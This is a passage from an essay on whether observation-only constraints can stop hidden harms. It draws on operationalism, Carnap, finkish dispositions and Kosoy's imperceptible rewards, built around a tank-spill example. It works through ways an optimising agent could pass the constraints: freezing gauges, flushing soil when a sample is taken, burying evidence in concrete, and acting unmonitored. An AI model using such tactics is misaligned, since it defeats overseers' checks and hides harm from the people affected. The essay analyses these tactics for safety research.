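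This objection applies to the constraint almost unchanged. If $\ell(s_t)$ is the true level and $o_t$ is the reading, the gauge is wrong when $o_t \neq \ell(s_t)$. That condition depends on the hidden state, so no observation-only constraint can express it. The designer may know that gauges sometimes fail, but that knowledge affects which policies pass only if the designer can turn it into a condition on the readings.

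Psychologists faced the same problem in practice. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described how to assess a test when no single operation defines the attribute it is supposed to measure. A researcher who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent to it, because an active rat uses more energy than a resting one. The researcher has to look for a pattern of evidence instead. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and with poor thinking under electric shock, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together these results favour anxiety, though none would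 alone.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe how people can come to trust a new measure over the one that first justified it. People originally trusted mercury thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. But the thermometer proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities that touch could not, such as stable melting points, so people eventually began to correct their sense of heat by the thermometer. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By the 1950s, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for whatever was distorting the teachers' view. Correcting the older measure by the newer one would make no sense if touch had defined temperature or teachers' opinions had defined intelligence.

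Similarly, engineers who find a wet floor under a tank will overrule a gauge that reads half full. The 5% rule doesn't provide for overruling the gauge.

Defenders of operationalism have replied to the objection by weakening their claims about operational definitions. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that he had gone too far, and suggested that knowing what people mean by a term requires knowing the conditions under which they would use it. Measurement is then only one of the term's uses, so a measurement can conflict with the others and be wrong. Uljana Feest reads the psychologists' operational definitions as provisional tools. Tolman, for example, never denied that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. More recently, Elina Vessonen has defended a "respectful" operationalism, in which researchers may define an attribute by a test if they have checked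 that the test captures the word's ordinary meaning and that the resulting concept is useful.

These are sensible accounts of scientific practice, but they are less useful for defending a constraint. A provisional definition is fairly harmless when the person using it is ready to withdraw it. But while an agent is planning, a policy that exploits a gap in the rule passes as easily as any other. The designer can revise the rule later, but only after learning about the spill from something other than the gauge. The agent may also be able to influence the observations used to check it, whereas Tolman's rats had no control over the feeding records.

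### Does a second gauge measure the same harm?

Bridgman held that more than one set of operations means more than one concept. Wilson, in *A Note on Operationism*, sets out the standard objection with thermometers. Suppose scientists define temperature by a mercury thermometer, then introduce a platinum resistance thermometer for places where mercury won't work. On a strict view there are now two concepts, yet surely both instruments measure the same temperature. In 1966 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that Bridgman's approach would multiply concepts without end and frustrate one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what people observe.

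If the tank also has a pressure sensor at the bottom, the original gauge might show that the tank is half full while the pressure implies that it is overflowing. An engineer would see a contradiction and check the tank. A strict operationalist would not, because they treat "gauge level" and "pressure level" as different quantities, so both readings may be correct.

The objection has less force against a constraint, because a constraint can use two sensors without assuming that they measure the same thing. It can limit the alarms from either sensor, or require the two to agree, and so exclude a policy that freezes only one of them. But the constraint does not include the reason for requiring agreement, which is the belief that both sensors respond to the same liquid level. That belief also helps engineers decide what to do when the sensors disagree. For example, a denser liquid raises the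 pressure at the bottom of the tank without raising the level, and engineers who know this can correct the pressure reading when the plant changes liquids. With only the constraint, they would not know whether to relax it or repair a sensor.

Bridgman allowed that two methods might measure the same thing, but he thought physicists had to demonstrate it. In his view, agreement between the methods wherever both could be used made this possible but did not prove it. Hempel had reason to find this too cautious for science, but it is good advice for anyone designing a constraint. Two gauges may agree throughout testing only because nobody has yet interfered with either.

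### Outside the range where the gauge works

In the eighteenth century the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were. He couldn't use an ordinary thermometer, because mercury vaporised and glass melted at those temperatures. He noticed that pieces of clay shrank in great heat, and built a scale on the assumption that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. Other people wanted his results in Fahrenheit, so he linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury range and the bottom of the clay range. He calculated by this method that his air furnace reached 21,877°F.

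Wedgwood's figures were much too high, and the chemist John Frederic Daniell argued this without relying on a rival thermometer. Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times the temperature of visible red heat. But anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, with too little extra fuel and draught to explain such a jump. Silver melts at about 1,760°F.

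Chang draws a partial defence of operationalism from this episode. Potters and chemists had good reason to think that temperature continued beyond the range of their thermometers, because they reached those temperatures by heating things for longer and left them by letting things cool. Heating and cooling are physical operations, though not measurements. Chang therefore recommends operationalism as a caution against extending a concept to new conditions without some operation to support it there.

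An optimising agent can also take a sensor beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Wedgwood heated his kilns to make pots, and his clay pieces misread the temperature by accident. But an agent under the tank rule keeps or discards each plan according to the gauge reading it leads to, so any spill caused by a plan it keeps will be one that the gauge fails to show.

Suppose the agent has 1,050 plans to choose from (the numbers are again invented). Fifty repair the tank. The other thousand let it spill, and ten of those also take the gauge outside its tested range, so that it reads low. If engineers tested the gauge on plans picked at random, it would be right about 99% of the time. The rule discards the 990 plans that spill while the gauge works. Of the 60 that remain, ten end in a spill that nobody notices. An agent that picked at random would therefore cause a spill 17% of the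 time instead of 95%. But if the agent picks the cheapest permitted plan, and making the gauge read low is cheaper than repairing the tank, it will choose one of the ten every time.

The extension objection is therefore more serious for a constraint than it was for operationalism. Arbital's apricot problem has the same structure.

Bridgman would advise remembering where each instrument stops being trustworthy. A designer could record the conditions in which engineers tested the gauge and forbid plans that go beyond them, but a rule about observations can't always exclude such plans. If the agent fills the tank with foam, the gauge may still show "half full", because the foam is part of the hidden state. Daniell could appeal to the fuel because everyone could see how much of it a furnace burned. A similar check on the tank would compare the gauge reading with the amount of liquid pumped in,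 but it would work only if the agent could not also alter the pump's records.

### What counts as an operation?

Bridgman counted calculations as operations, which he called "paper-and-pencil" operations. He knew that nobody directly measures the stress inside a solid body or the wave function in quantum mechanics, and that physicists calculate them instead. He never thought that every concept in physics had to get its meaning in the laboratory, and he called it a widespread misconception that his method required this.

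The Yale physicist Henry Margenau replied that operationalism is either trivial or too restrictive. It is trivial if operations include calculations and thoughts, because every concept that anyone reasons about then involves some operation. It is too restrictive if operations include only laboratory procedures, because physics needs concepts that no laboratory procedure defines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman never resolved this dilemma. He stopped giving instruments absolute privilege but still preferred them, without a convincing reason.

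A designer faces a similar choice over what counts as an observation. Suppose a program estimates soil contamination from the position of the drain valve, the volume of liquid missing and a map of the pipes. If the designer counts this estimate as an observation, a limit on it can forbid draining the overflow. But the estimate is a model's conclusion about the soil, so the limit is a hidden-state constraint and is only as good as the model. If the designer counts only what the sensors deliver, the constraint still applies only to observations, but it can't rule out the contamination.

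Unlike Bridgman, the designer has a good reason to prefer instruments. People can compare a predicted gauge reading with the actual one, even if they disagree about everything behind it. A designer may reasonably accept the more restrictive option for that reason, provided something else protects the soil.

### Doing without hidden terms

Bridgman allowed theoretical concepts as long as some part of the theory was connected to observations. Others asked whether scientists needed such concepts at all. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) set out the argument that they don't. Scientists use terms such as "magnetic field" to get from some observations to others. If a term fails to do this, it is useless. If it succeeds, there must be a direct connection between the observations, which scientists could state without the term.

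Hempel developed the argument from remarks by the psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, but he did not accept its conclusion. Part of the argument is provably correct, however, and is the best defence of a purely observational approach. Let $\Sigma$ be a theory and $\tau$ its observational vocabulary, as in the discussion of Beth's theorem. Let $\Sigma_\tau$ be the set of all sentences that follow from $\Sigma$ and use only $\tau$.

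1. Suppose that an observation report $O_1$, together with $\Sigma$, implies a prediction $O_2$, and that both use only $\tau$.
2. Then $\Sigma$ by itself implies the sentence "if $O_1$, then $O_2$".
3. That sentence uses only $\tau$, so it belongs to $\Sigma_\tau$.
4. Therefore $O_1$ together with $\Sigma_\tau$ also implies $O_2$.

Removing the hidden terms thus preserves every deduction from one observation to another. But it leaves an infinite and disorderly collection of sentences, whereas a proper theory has axioms that people can recognise. William Craig, who also proved the interpolation theorem used earlier, showed in 1953 that suitable axioms always exist, provided that a mechanical procedure can recognise the original theory's vocabulary, axioms and valid proofs. His method generates the sentences of $\Sigma_\tau$ one after another and replaces the $n$th sentence with $n$ copies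 of itself, joined by "and". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, one counts the copies and compares the repeated sentence with the one at that place in the sequence. Repeating a sentence doesn't change what it implies, so the new axioms have exactly the same consequences as $\Sigma_\tau$.

Hempel objected that the resulting axioms are always infinite and give no insight. He also thought the method could lose predictions that are merely probable. In his simplified example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in warmer air. "White phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" are the theoretical terms. No observation in this theory strictly implies another, because a different substance might have all five properties and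 not catch fire, so Craig's method leaves only truths of logic. Yet a chemist who found all five properties in a sample would reasonably conclude that it was white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire above 30°C.

A model that assigns probabilities avoids this loss. Suppose that 1% of samples are white phosphorus, all of which show the five signs and catch fire. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the other samples shows the five signs and that none of the others burns. A table of signs and fires that never mentions phosphorus still gives the chance that a sample with all five signs will catch fire:

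$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

The agent's distribution over observation histories, $P_\pi(o_{0:H})$, is a table of this kind. Summing over the hidden states removes them but keeps the probability of every sequence of sensor reports. Eliminating hidden terms therefore works even better for a predictive agent than Hempel believed it would for a scientific theory. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* also rejects the argument from lost inductive power, but contends that the rewritten theory may fail to explain what the original explained, on any of ten leading accounts of explanation. An operator might notice this loss too, because the table predicts a silent alarm without indicating whether the tank is sound or the gauge is stuck.

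Prohibitions fare much worse than predictions. Consider a simplified tank with no false alarms. Let $S(x)$ mean that the tank spills on day $x$, $W(x)$ that the gauge works that day, and $A(x)$ that the alarm sounds. Only $A$ is observational. The theory $\Sigma$ has two sentences:

$$\forall x\,\big(S(x) \wedge W(x) \rightarrow A(x)\big), \qquad \forall x\,\big(A(x) \rightarrow S(x)\big).$$

A spill sets off the alarm if the gauge works, and the alarm sounds only when there is a spill. The designer wants to prohibit spills, so the requirement is $\forall x\,\neg S(x)$.

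One way to eliminate the hidden term is to keep only what the prohibition implies about observations. Together with $\Sigma$, the prohibition implies that the alarm never sounds, and anything else it implies about alarms follows from that. The observational version of "never spill" is therefore "never sound the alarm", and a tank with a frozen gauge complies with it even if the tank spills every day.

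No observational requirement that can be satisfied would guarantee that there are no spills, because whatever the record of alarms, $\Sigma$ allows the possibility that the gauge was broken and the tank spilled on every silent day. The designer must therefore choose between a rule that permits the frozen gauge and one that forbids everything. A ban on contaminating the soil has no observational consequences at all, because no sensor responds to contamination, so its observational version permits every policy.

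Hempel recognised the gap behind this result, which is that the sentences linking a theory to observations do not generally give each theoretical sentence an observational equivalent, even though all the deductions between observations are preserved.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested removing theoretical terms differently, by replacing each one with "there is some property such that". The prohibition then requires that some properties $S$ and $W$ fit the two sentences above and that no day has the property $S$. This is true whenever the alarm stays silent, even if there is liquid on the floor, because nothing in the new sentence ties $S$ to spills and so one can choose an $S that applies to no day.

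### Where the parallel breaks down

Operationalism is a thesis about what concepts mean, while a constraint is a design choice. A designer can adopt the constraint while believing that spills are real and that alarms are only evidence of them. Similarly, the authorities fine drivers according to a speed camera's reading without concluding that "speed" means whatever the camera shows. To refute the tank rule, a critic therefore has to show that the agent has a harmful policy that satisfies the rule, not just that "spill" means more than "alarm". If the agent can't touch the gauge or open the valve to the soil, there may be no such policy, and the rule may work well even though the corresponding theory of meaning is false.

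Even if operationalism were true, that would not be enough to justify the rule. Bridgman held that a question has meaning if we can find operations that would answer it. Someone could dig up the soil beside the tank and test it, so a strict operationalist can say that the soil is contaminated and object to draining the overflow there. An observation-only constraint is narrower than Bridgman's doctrine because it depends only on the sensors the agent actually has. The operationalist would have trouble only with a harm that no possible test could reveal. Bridgman included "Are there parts of nature forever beyond our detection?" in a list of questions that readers might examine for meaning, and left the answer to them.

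A designer could try to use this difference by constraining what a soil test would show if someone ran it. But defining a condition by the result of a possible test has its own difficulties, as Rudolf Carnap found in defining solubility for things that nobody ever puts in water.

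## Does it help to constrain what an inspection would show?

The 5% rule permits draining because no sensor responds to the soil. But anyone with a drill could find the contamination, so the designer might constrain what such a person would find. The rule would then require that if someone sampled the soil, the sample would be clean. The agent would have to satisfy this rule whether or not anyone took a sample.

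This inspection rule still mentions only observations, but they belong to a different policy from the one the agent plans to follow. Let $\pi^{k}$ be the policy that copies $\pi$ until day $k$ and then samples the soil. The rule permits $\pi$ if

$$P_{\pi^{k}}(\text{the sample is dirty}) \le 0.05 \quad \text{for every day } k.$$

Repairing and draining can produce identical gauge readings, and the equivalence proof shows that no constraint on those readings can then separate them. But a sample would be clean after a repair and dirty after draining, so a rule about what the sample would show permits repairing and forbids draining, even if nobody drills to take one. A similar rule about a dipstick would expose a frozen gauge.

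If nobody ever takes a sample, nothing corrects the agent's forecast, though occasional random sampling would help. The larger difficulty is defining "would" in "what an inspection would show". Philosophers had already struggled with this when they tried to define properties by the results of possible tests.

### Tests that nobody carries out

The weakest version of the rule requires only that every sample taken is clean. An inspector can check this against the laboratory's records, but an agent can satisfy it by locking the gate so that nobody takes any samples.

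Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, found the same fault in an obvious definition of solubility. The definition calls a thing soluble in water if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water:

$$\text{Soluble}(x) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,\big(\text{InWater}(x,t) \rightarrow \text{Dissolves}(x,t)\big).$$

Carnap considered a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody had ever put it in water and nobody ever could, so it was never in water and failed to dissolve. The right-hand side of the definition is therefore true, and the definition makes the match soluble, even though wood doesn't dissolve.

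Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence, which puts the test condition first:

$$\forall x\,\forall t\,\Big(\text{InWater}(x,t) \rightarrow \big(\text{Soluble}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{Dissolves}(x,t)\big)\Big).$$

In words, if someone puts a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The sentence no longer implies that the match is soluble or that it is insoluble, because it covers only things that are put in water. Carnap called the cases it doesn't cover the predicate's "region of indeterminateness".

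The corresponding reduction sentence for the tank is that if someone samples a patch of soil, the patch is contaminated if and only if the sample is dirty. This is an improvement, because locking the gate no longer makes the soil count as clean. But a constraint has to either permit or forbid each policy, and the reduction sentence gives no reason to do either when nobody samples the soil.

Further laws can settle more of the open cases. Carnap's example is the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve in water, so the burnt match was insoluble too. For the soil, an engineer might add the law that two patches that received the same liquid are either both contaminated or both clean. A sample from one patch would then settle the other. Some cases remain open, such as whether a substance that nobody has ever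 put in water is soluble.

Carnap acknowledged that scientists discover these laws in cases they can test, then decide to apply them in cases they can't. That decision is harmless for a match but riskier for an agent that chooses among plans, because the law may fail in the very cases people can't test, and those cases may be useful to the agent.

One property can also have several reduction sentences. An electric current heats its conductor, deflects a magnetic needle, and separates silver or hydrogen out of a solution, and Carnap allowed a separate sentence for each of these ways to measure it. Bridgman would have suspected that the different methods involve several concepts, but Carnap saw only one. Together, the sentences imply that the methods agree, which is a factual claim.

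Carnap also refused to count a sentence as a reduction sentence if its test is impossible. For example, a sentence could not explain how to use a term that applies only to things lit by rays travelling at 400,000 kilometres per second, which is faster than light. This restriction matters for the tank because an agent may be able to make a test impossible.

### What a sample would show

The inspection rule is stronger than anything in Carnap's scheme because it concerns what would happen if someone took a sample. Philosophers of perception relied on conditionals of this kind for decades. Phenomenalists held that facts about physical objects depend entirely on facts about actual and possible experiences, and many hoped to translate every statement about objects into statements about experience. *Factual Phenomenalism* (Bolender, 1998) describes C. I. Lewis's proposal that "there is a doorknob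 in front of me" entails that if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach out and grasp it, I would very probably have the feeling of touching one.

Roderick Chisholm replied in 1948 that if a statement $A$ entails $E$, then $A$ together with any further statement $B$ also entails $E$. To show that $A$ does not entail $E$, it is therefore enough to find a $B$ that could be true along with $A$ and would make $E$ false. If $B$ is "I am paralysed, but I have hallucinations of moving my hands", there may still be a doorknob in front of me that I seem to see and seem to reach for, but I am unlikely to feel it. Similarly, the only book in front of me may be red without looking red, if a strong blue light is shining on it.

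Lewis could have added the normal conditions that there is a doorknob and that I am neither paralysed nor hallucinating. But a phenomenalist then has to translate "I am not paralysed" into statements about experience as well. That translation needs its own normal conditions, so the same problem arises again.

The same argument applies to the soil. A sample from contaminated soil could still test clean, because the drill might hit a clean pocket or the laboratory might mix up its labels. The designer can specify a competent person with working equipment, but whether the equipment works is a fact about the hidden state. The designer can also have the laboratory analyse a sample known to be dirty, but somebody has to know that this sample is dirty and that nobody has swapped it.

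Chisholm's objection defeats a translation, but a constraint can still work when conditions are sometimes abnormal. If laboratories mix up 1% of their labels, the forecasts shift slightly and the 5% limit still separates the repair from the drain. In ordinary laboratory work, people stop checking at some point, and usually nothing goes wrong. The regress of checks becomes serious when the agent can create the abnormal conditions itself, because it can interfere at whatever point the checks stop.

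The philosopher C. B. Martin described a different weakness in 1994. Suppose "the wire is live" means "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow into the conductor". Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device, which he called an electro-fink, that detects any contact and instantly makes the wire live. The conditional is then true of the wire even while it is dead. A reverse device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the conditional is false of the wire even while it is live. Philosophers call such dispositions *finkish*, because the test changes the property it was meant to reveal.

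An agent could exploit this by draining the overflow into the soil and burying a system that flushes the soil clean as soon as a drill breaks the surface. If the flush is quick enough, a sample taken on any day $k$ would be clean, so the plan would satisfy the inspection rule. But the soil stays contaminated as long as nobody digs. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their emissions when their software detected a test. Better instruments would not help, because the sample accurately reflects the soil's condition when it is taken.

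In 1997, the philosopher David Lewis suggested a repair, which is roughly to ask what would happen if the test took place *and the object kept the internal property it has now*. For the tank, the rule would require a sample to be clean if someone took it while the soil kept its present composition. This excludes the flushing system, but the rule is no longer observation-only because the soil's composition is part of the hidden state.

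### All possible tests at once

Bolender accepts that Chisholm refuted the translations, but thinks phenomenalism can do without them. Materialists about the mind had faced a similar objection. If brains and computers can both feel pain, there may be no single physical condition that every pain requires. Many materialists gave up looking for one and claimed only that the physical facts as a whole determine the mental facts. Bolender similarly proposes that two possible worlds agree on every physical fact if they agree on everything true about the experiences people have and the experiences they would have in other circumstances.

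The claim has to cover the totality of experience, because any smaller body of experience leaves room for doubt. The philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that if his telephone suddenly seemed to turn into a flowerpot, he would still say that there had been a telephone. Bolender imagines a voice out of nowhere that correctly predicts one absurd experience after another, including chicks with tiny umbrellas climbing out of a crack in the earth, and then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Anyone who lived through this would have some reason to doubt that there had even been a telephone.

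If Bolender is right, contaminated soil always makes a difference to the result of some possible inspection. The flushing system, for example, would show up if someone dug up its pipes or analysed the soil by a method that didn't trigger it. This is encouraging, but a designer can't write down every possible experience, and an agent's own sensors provide only a small fraction of them. Beth's theorem also poses some difficulty for Bolender's position. If a first-order theory covered both objects and experiences, and the facts about experiences in it settled the facts about objects, then objects could be defined in terms of experiences after all. Bolender can reply that the claim is about possible worlds, and that nobody has such a theory.

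The idea that all possible tests together make up the state has a precise version for artificial agents. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability that the observations will follow if the agent takes the actions. A predictive state representation describes a system's state entirely by the predictions for a set of tests, which are enough to work out the prediction for every other test.

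Their example is a row of five positions. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right at random, and "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system was already at that end. If the system starts at the right-hand end, the chance that a reset would give 1 is 1 before any floats, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and approaches 0.2 as the floats continue. No fixed number of recent steps is enough to predict this chance exactly, since a long run of floats may have started at any time. But two predictions are enough: the chance that a reset would give 1 now, and the chance that it would after one more float.

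Littman and colleagues prove that if a system has a model with $n$ hidden states, predictions for at most $n$ tests are enough to predict every other test, even if those predictions can only be combined as a weighted sum. Each test has an outcome vector, which lists its probability of success from each hidden state. At most $n$ vectors of length $n$ can be linearly independent, so every test's vector is a linear combination of the vectors in a maximal independent set.

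For the soil there are two hidden states, clean and contaminated. Suppose the two most useful tests have these outcome vectors, with the clean state first:

$$u(\text{wait, no alarm}) = (0.98,\ 0.98), \qquad u(\text{sample, dirty}) = (0.01,\ 0.95).$$

The vectors are independent, so the tests together capture the difference between clean and contaminated soil, even though sampling is imperfect. Without the second test, every remaining vector has two equal entries, so one test is enough to predict everything, and the predictions contain no information about contamination.

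### Rewards that the agent does not perceive

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar construction to give agents goals that concern more than their own observations. One motivating case is a donor in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. The donor wants to save lives but will probably never see the result.

The first idea one might try is to let the reward depend on the hidden state. Kosoy shows that this can make the problem impossible to learn, with an example that fits a tank with two valves. The reward is 1 for each day on which the overflow goes into a sealed basin and 0 for each day on which it goes into the soil. There are two possible plants:

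| | Open the left valve | Open the right valve |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | Basin, reward 1 | Soil, reward 0 |
| Second plant | Soil, reward 0 | Basin, reward 1 |

The agent knows all this but not which plant it is in, and it can only ever observe a blank. It can switch valves at any time, so nothing it does is irreversible, but it will never find out which valve to use.

The agent could still score itself by the reward it expects, given what it has seen. If the two plants are equally likely, that score is always ½. For any given policy this leaves the expected total unchanged, but it conceals how much the agent loses through ignorance. Suppose the reward on the starting day is ½ and each later day counts for $\gamma = 0.9$ times as much as the day before. The best total by the agent's own score, and the best total for an agent that knew the plant from the start, are

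$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 9.5.$$

Kosoy attributes the problem to a reward that differs between two states no experiment could tell apart. It is as if the donor cared about an undetectable being that made no difference to anything. Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*, each of which specifies the probability of every observation after every possible sequence of actions and earlier observations. An instrumental state therefore contains the prediction for every test that Littman and colleagues would allow. Two situations that would give the same results in every experiment are the same instrumental state.

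A reward function $R$ on instrumental states has to meet two conditions. The first is that it treats a mixture of states as a lottery between them:

$$R\big(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta'\big) = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta').$$

No experiment could distinguish the mixture from the lottery, so a reward that treated them differently would again depend on something unobservable. The condition is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose that digging on either side of the tank destroys the evidence on the other side. At one site, either both sides are contaminated or neither is, with equal chances. At another, exactly one side is contaminated, with equal chances for each side. At both sites, a dig on either side finds contamination half the time, and nobody can check both sides. The sites therefore share an instrumental state, and no reward of this kind can penalise contamination on both sides specifically.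 It can penalise the average number of contaminated sides, which is one at both sites.

The second condition is that $R$ is continuous. This means that for any margin the designer chooses, the predictions for tests up to some fixed length must determine the reward to within that margin. This excludes some natural rules about delayed harm. Suppose a leak stays hidden for $n$ days and then sets off the alarm forever. As $n$ grows, the predictions for any test of fixed length become the same as for a tank with no leak. A continuous reward must therefore approach the reward for no leak, so it can't treat all such leaks as equally bad regardless of how long they stay hidden. The diagnosability table had a similar case, in which a fault always shows eventually but there is no fixed limit on the delay.

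In return, Kosoy proves that every such reward is measurable in principle. For any continuous $R$ with values between 0 and 1 that meets the mixture condition, there is an experiment $\pi$ that is certain to end, and a way $r$ of scoring its history, such that

$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\big[r(h)\big]$$

for every instrumental state $\mu$. The average score over possible runs of the experiment is exactly the reward, so the estimate is unbiased. At the site where one dig spoils the other, the agent could toss a coin to choose a side, dig there, and report 2 if the soil is dirty and 0 if it is clean. The average is the expected number of contaminated sides (halving the scores would bring the range to between 0 and 1). A single run can be far out, however, and the agent can't always repeat the experiment, because the first run may have changed the soil.

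The theorem is about the state at the start of the experiment. Kosoy illustrates this with an imagined agent that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control machinery that shapes scrap metal, and a few mice cause havoc inside. The sounds from the box only hint at what is happening. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins anything already made. The agent can therefore learn which levers work by opening the shutter from time to time, but to keep any paperclips it must leave the shutter closed and never see them.

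The box differs from a finkish case because the agent glimpses the metal before the test destroys it. If opening the shutter always ruined the metal first, and the paperclips had no other effect that the agent could observe, they would make no difference to the instrumental state, and no reward of this kind could depend on them. The flushing system under the tank limits a rule about samples in the same way, unless some other test can get around it.

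### When nobody can take a sample any more

While people can still sample the soil, the repaired tank and the drained tank are in different instrumental states. Now suppose the agent covers the site with so much concrete that nobody can ever reach the soil, and contamination has no other observable effect. Let $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\theta_{\text{dirty}}$ be the two states after this. For every later history $h$, action $a$ and observation $o$,

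$$\theta_{\text{clean}}(o \mid ha) = \theta_{\text{dirty}}(o \mid ha).$$

They are therefore the same instrumental state, so any reward on instrumental states must value them equally. In Carnap's terms, "the soil is contaminated" is still confirmable, because people know what observation would support it, but no longer testable, because they have no way to make that observation.

The designer has to decide how to count soil that nobody can test. If it counts as clean, the agent can drain the overflow and then pour concrete over the soil. If the soil must pass on every day of the plan, the agent can pour the concrete first and leave a pipe through it for the overflow. If untestable soil counts as contaminated, both plans fail. That is the safer choice, but it also forbids paving over clean soil for a car park. And if a landslide buries the site, no plan can pass, including the plan to repair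 the tank.

A reward can also distinguish the two cases if it depends on the interaction history as well as on the current instrumental state. Kosoy calls such rewards *semi-instrumental*. The two tanks have different histories, because only one includes the command to open the drain. But an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again. Kosoy also warns that these rewards are too flexible to be much use for identifying an agent's goals, because every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward.

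A record of commands also helps only if someone knows where the drain led. A sample taken before the concrete was poured would show this, so it is important to inspect while that is still possible.

The designer might try to save the inspection rule by asking what a sample would have shown *without the concrete*. With an accurate model this works, because the modified plan drains the overflow into soil that people can still reach. But someone has to specify which steps to remove from the plan before making the prediction. This is easy for the concrete but less clear for the flushing system, because the same pipes might be a safety measure at another plant. To choose correctly, the designer needs to know how each step affects the link between the soil and the sample, which is knowledge about the hidden state.

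### The agent's own end and the price of inspection

An agent's observations also stop if someone switches it off. Suppose the tank's agent sets a valve to open an hour after its own shutdown. It will receive no readings after the valve opens, whether the soil is clean or contaminated.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats this as a real limitation. Its example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stepping in front of the bullets. If a special observation, repeated forever, represents the robot's destruction, then all such endings are the same instrumental state with the same reward, so the robot can't prefer the ending in which the person survives. One could instead imagine the robot as a "ghost" that keeps observing the world but can't affect it, though Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on. Allowing entirely unobservable rewards would solve the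 problem, but would give up any guarantee that the agent can learn. Kosoy prefers to have the agent consult an advisor who already knows which irreversible steps are acceptable, but leaves the proof that this works for later.

For the tank, a more practical option is to base the rule on what the plant's inspectors would find, because they keep observing after the agent stops. But this rule has the same problems with concrete and flushing systems as before.

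Kosoy also proves a bound on how much an agent loses while learning about rewards it has to measure by experiment. The bound applies to agents that see the full state but don't know how the reward depends on it, such as a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The proof uses an agent that alternates between pursuing its current best guess and running an experiment. As the agent's horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows, the bound on its average loss shrinks roughly as the cube root of $1-\gamma$, compared with the square root when it perceives its rewards directly. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.001. Longer experiments increase the bound for rewards measured by experiment.

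The proof assumes there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from. Burying the only evidence of contamination may well be such a mistake, so the bound gives no assurance about the concrete.

### Agents that learn when they are not being watched

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) studies a setting of this kind with agents that learn. In one example, a household robot does chores and gets feedback from its owner or from home sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable. The model separates the reward, which the environment generates at every step, from the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees that reward. The agent should maximise the true reward, including the part it can't see.

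Unlike the tank's agent, the robot sees the full state of its surroundings and lacks only the reward. It is as if the tank's agent could see that the soil was wet but didn't know that wet soil was bad. The results are therefore about learning what counts as harm, not about detecting it.

Parisi and colleagues show why treating a missing reward as zero, the simplest way to handle it, fails. In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A gives a reward of -10 and coming back gives 2, while a round trip between B and C gains 1 and loses 1. The agent sees a reward only if it asks for monitoring. If it treats unseen rewards as zero, it can go to A unmonitored, ask for monitoring on the way back, and appear to gain 2 on every round trip while actually losing 8. Agents trained this way in small grid worlds walked straight over penalty squares without asking for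 monitoring. Discarding the unmonitored steps didn't work either, because those agents learned to ask for monitoring all the time, even though doing so reduced their reward.

What worked was to learn a model of the rewards from monitored steps and use it to fill in the missing ones. Parisi and colleagues prove that this leads to the best policy under three conditions, given finitely many states and actions:

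- The agent can keep returning to every situation.
- For every action in every state of the environment, the agent can eventually see the reward.
- Whenever the monitor shows a reward, it is the true one.

These conditions exclude most of what makes hidden harms difficult. The second excludes damage that nobody can ever observe, and the third excludes sensor tampering. The result is still useful for a plant where inspections are merely infrequent. An agent that learns during inspections that contamination is bad can apply this on other days, and doesn't treat contamination as acceptable when the inspector is absent.

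Learning this may require the agent to do something that looks wasteful. In a task from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, but it sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, which carries a penalty. An agent that is optimistic about everything it hasn't seen expects the same reward from both coins, so it takes the nearer one and never learns that the other is better.

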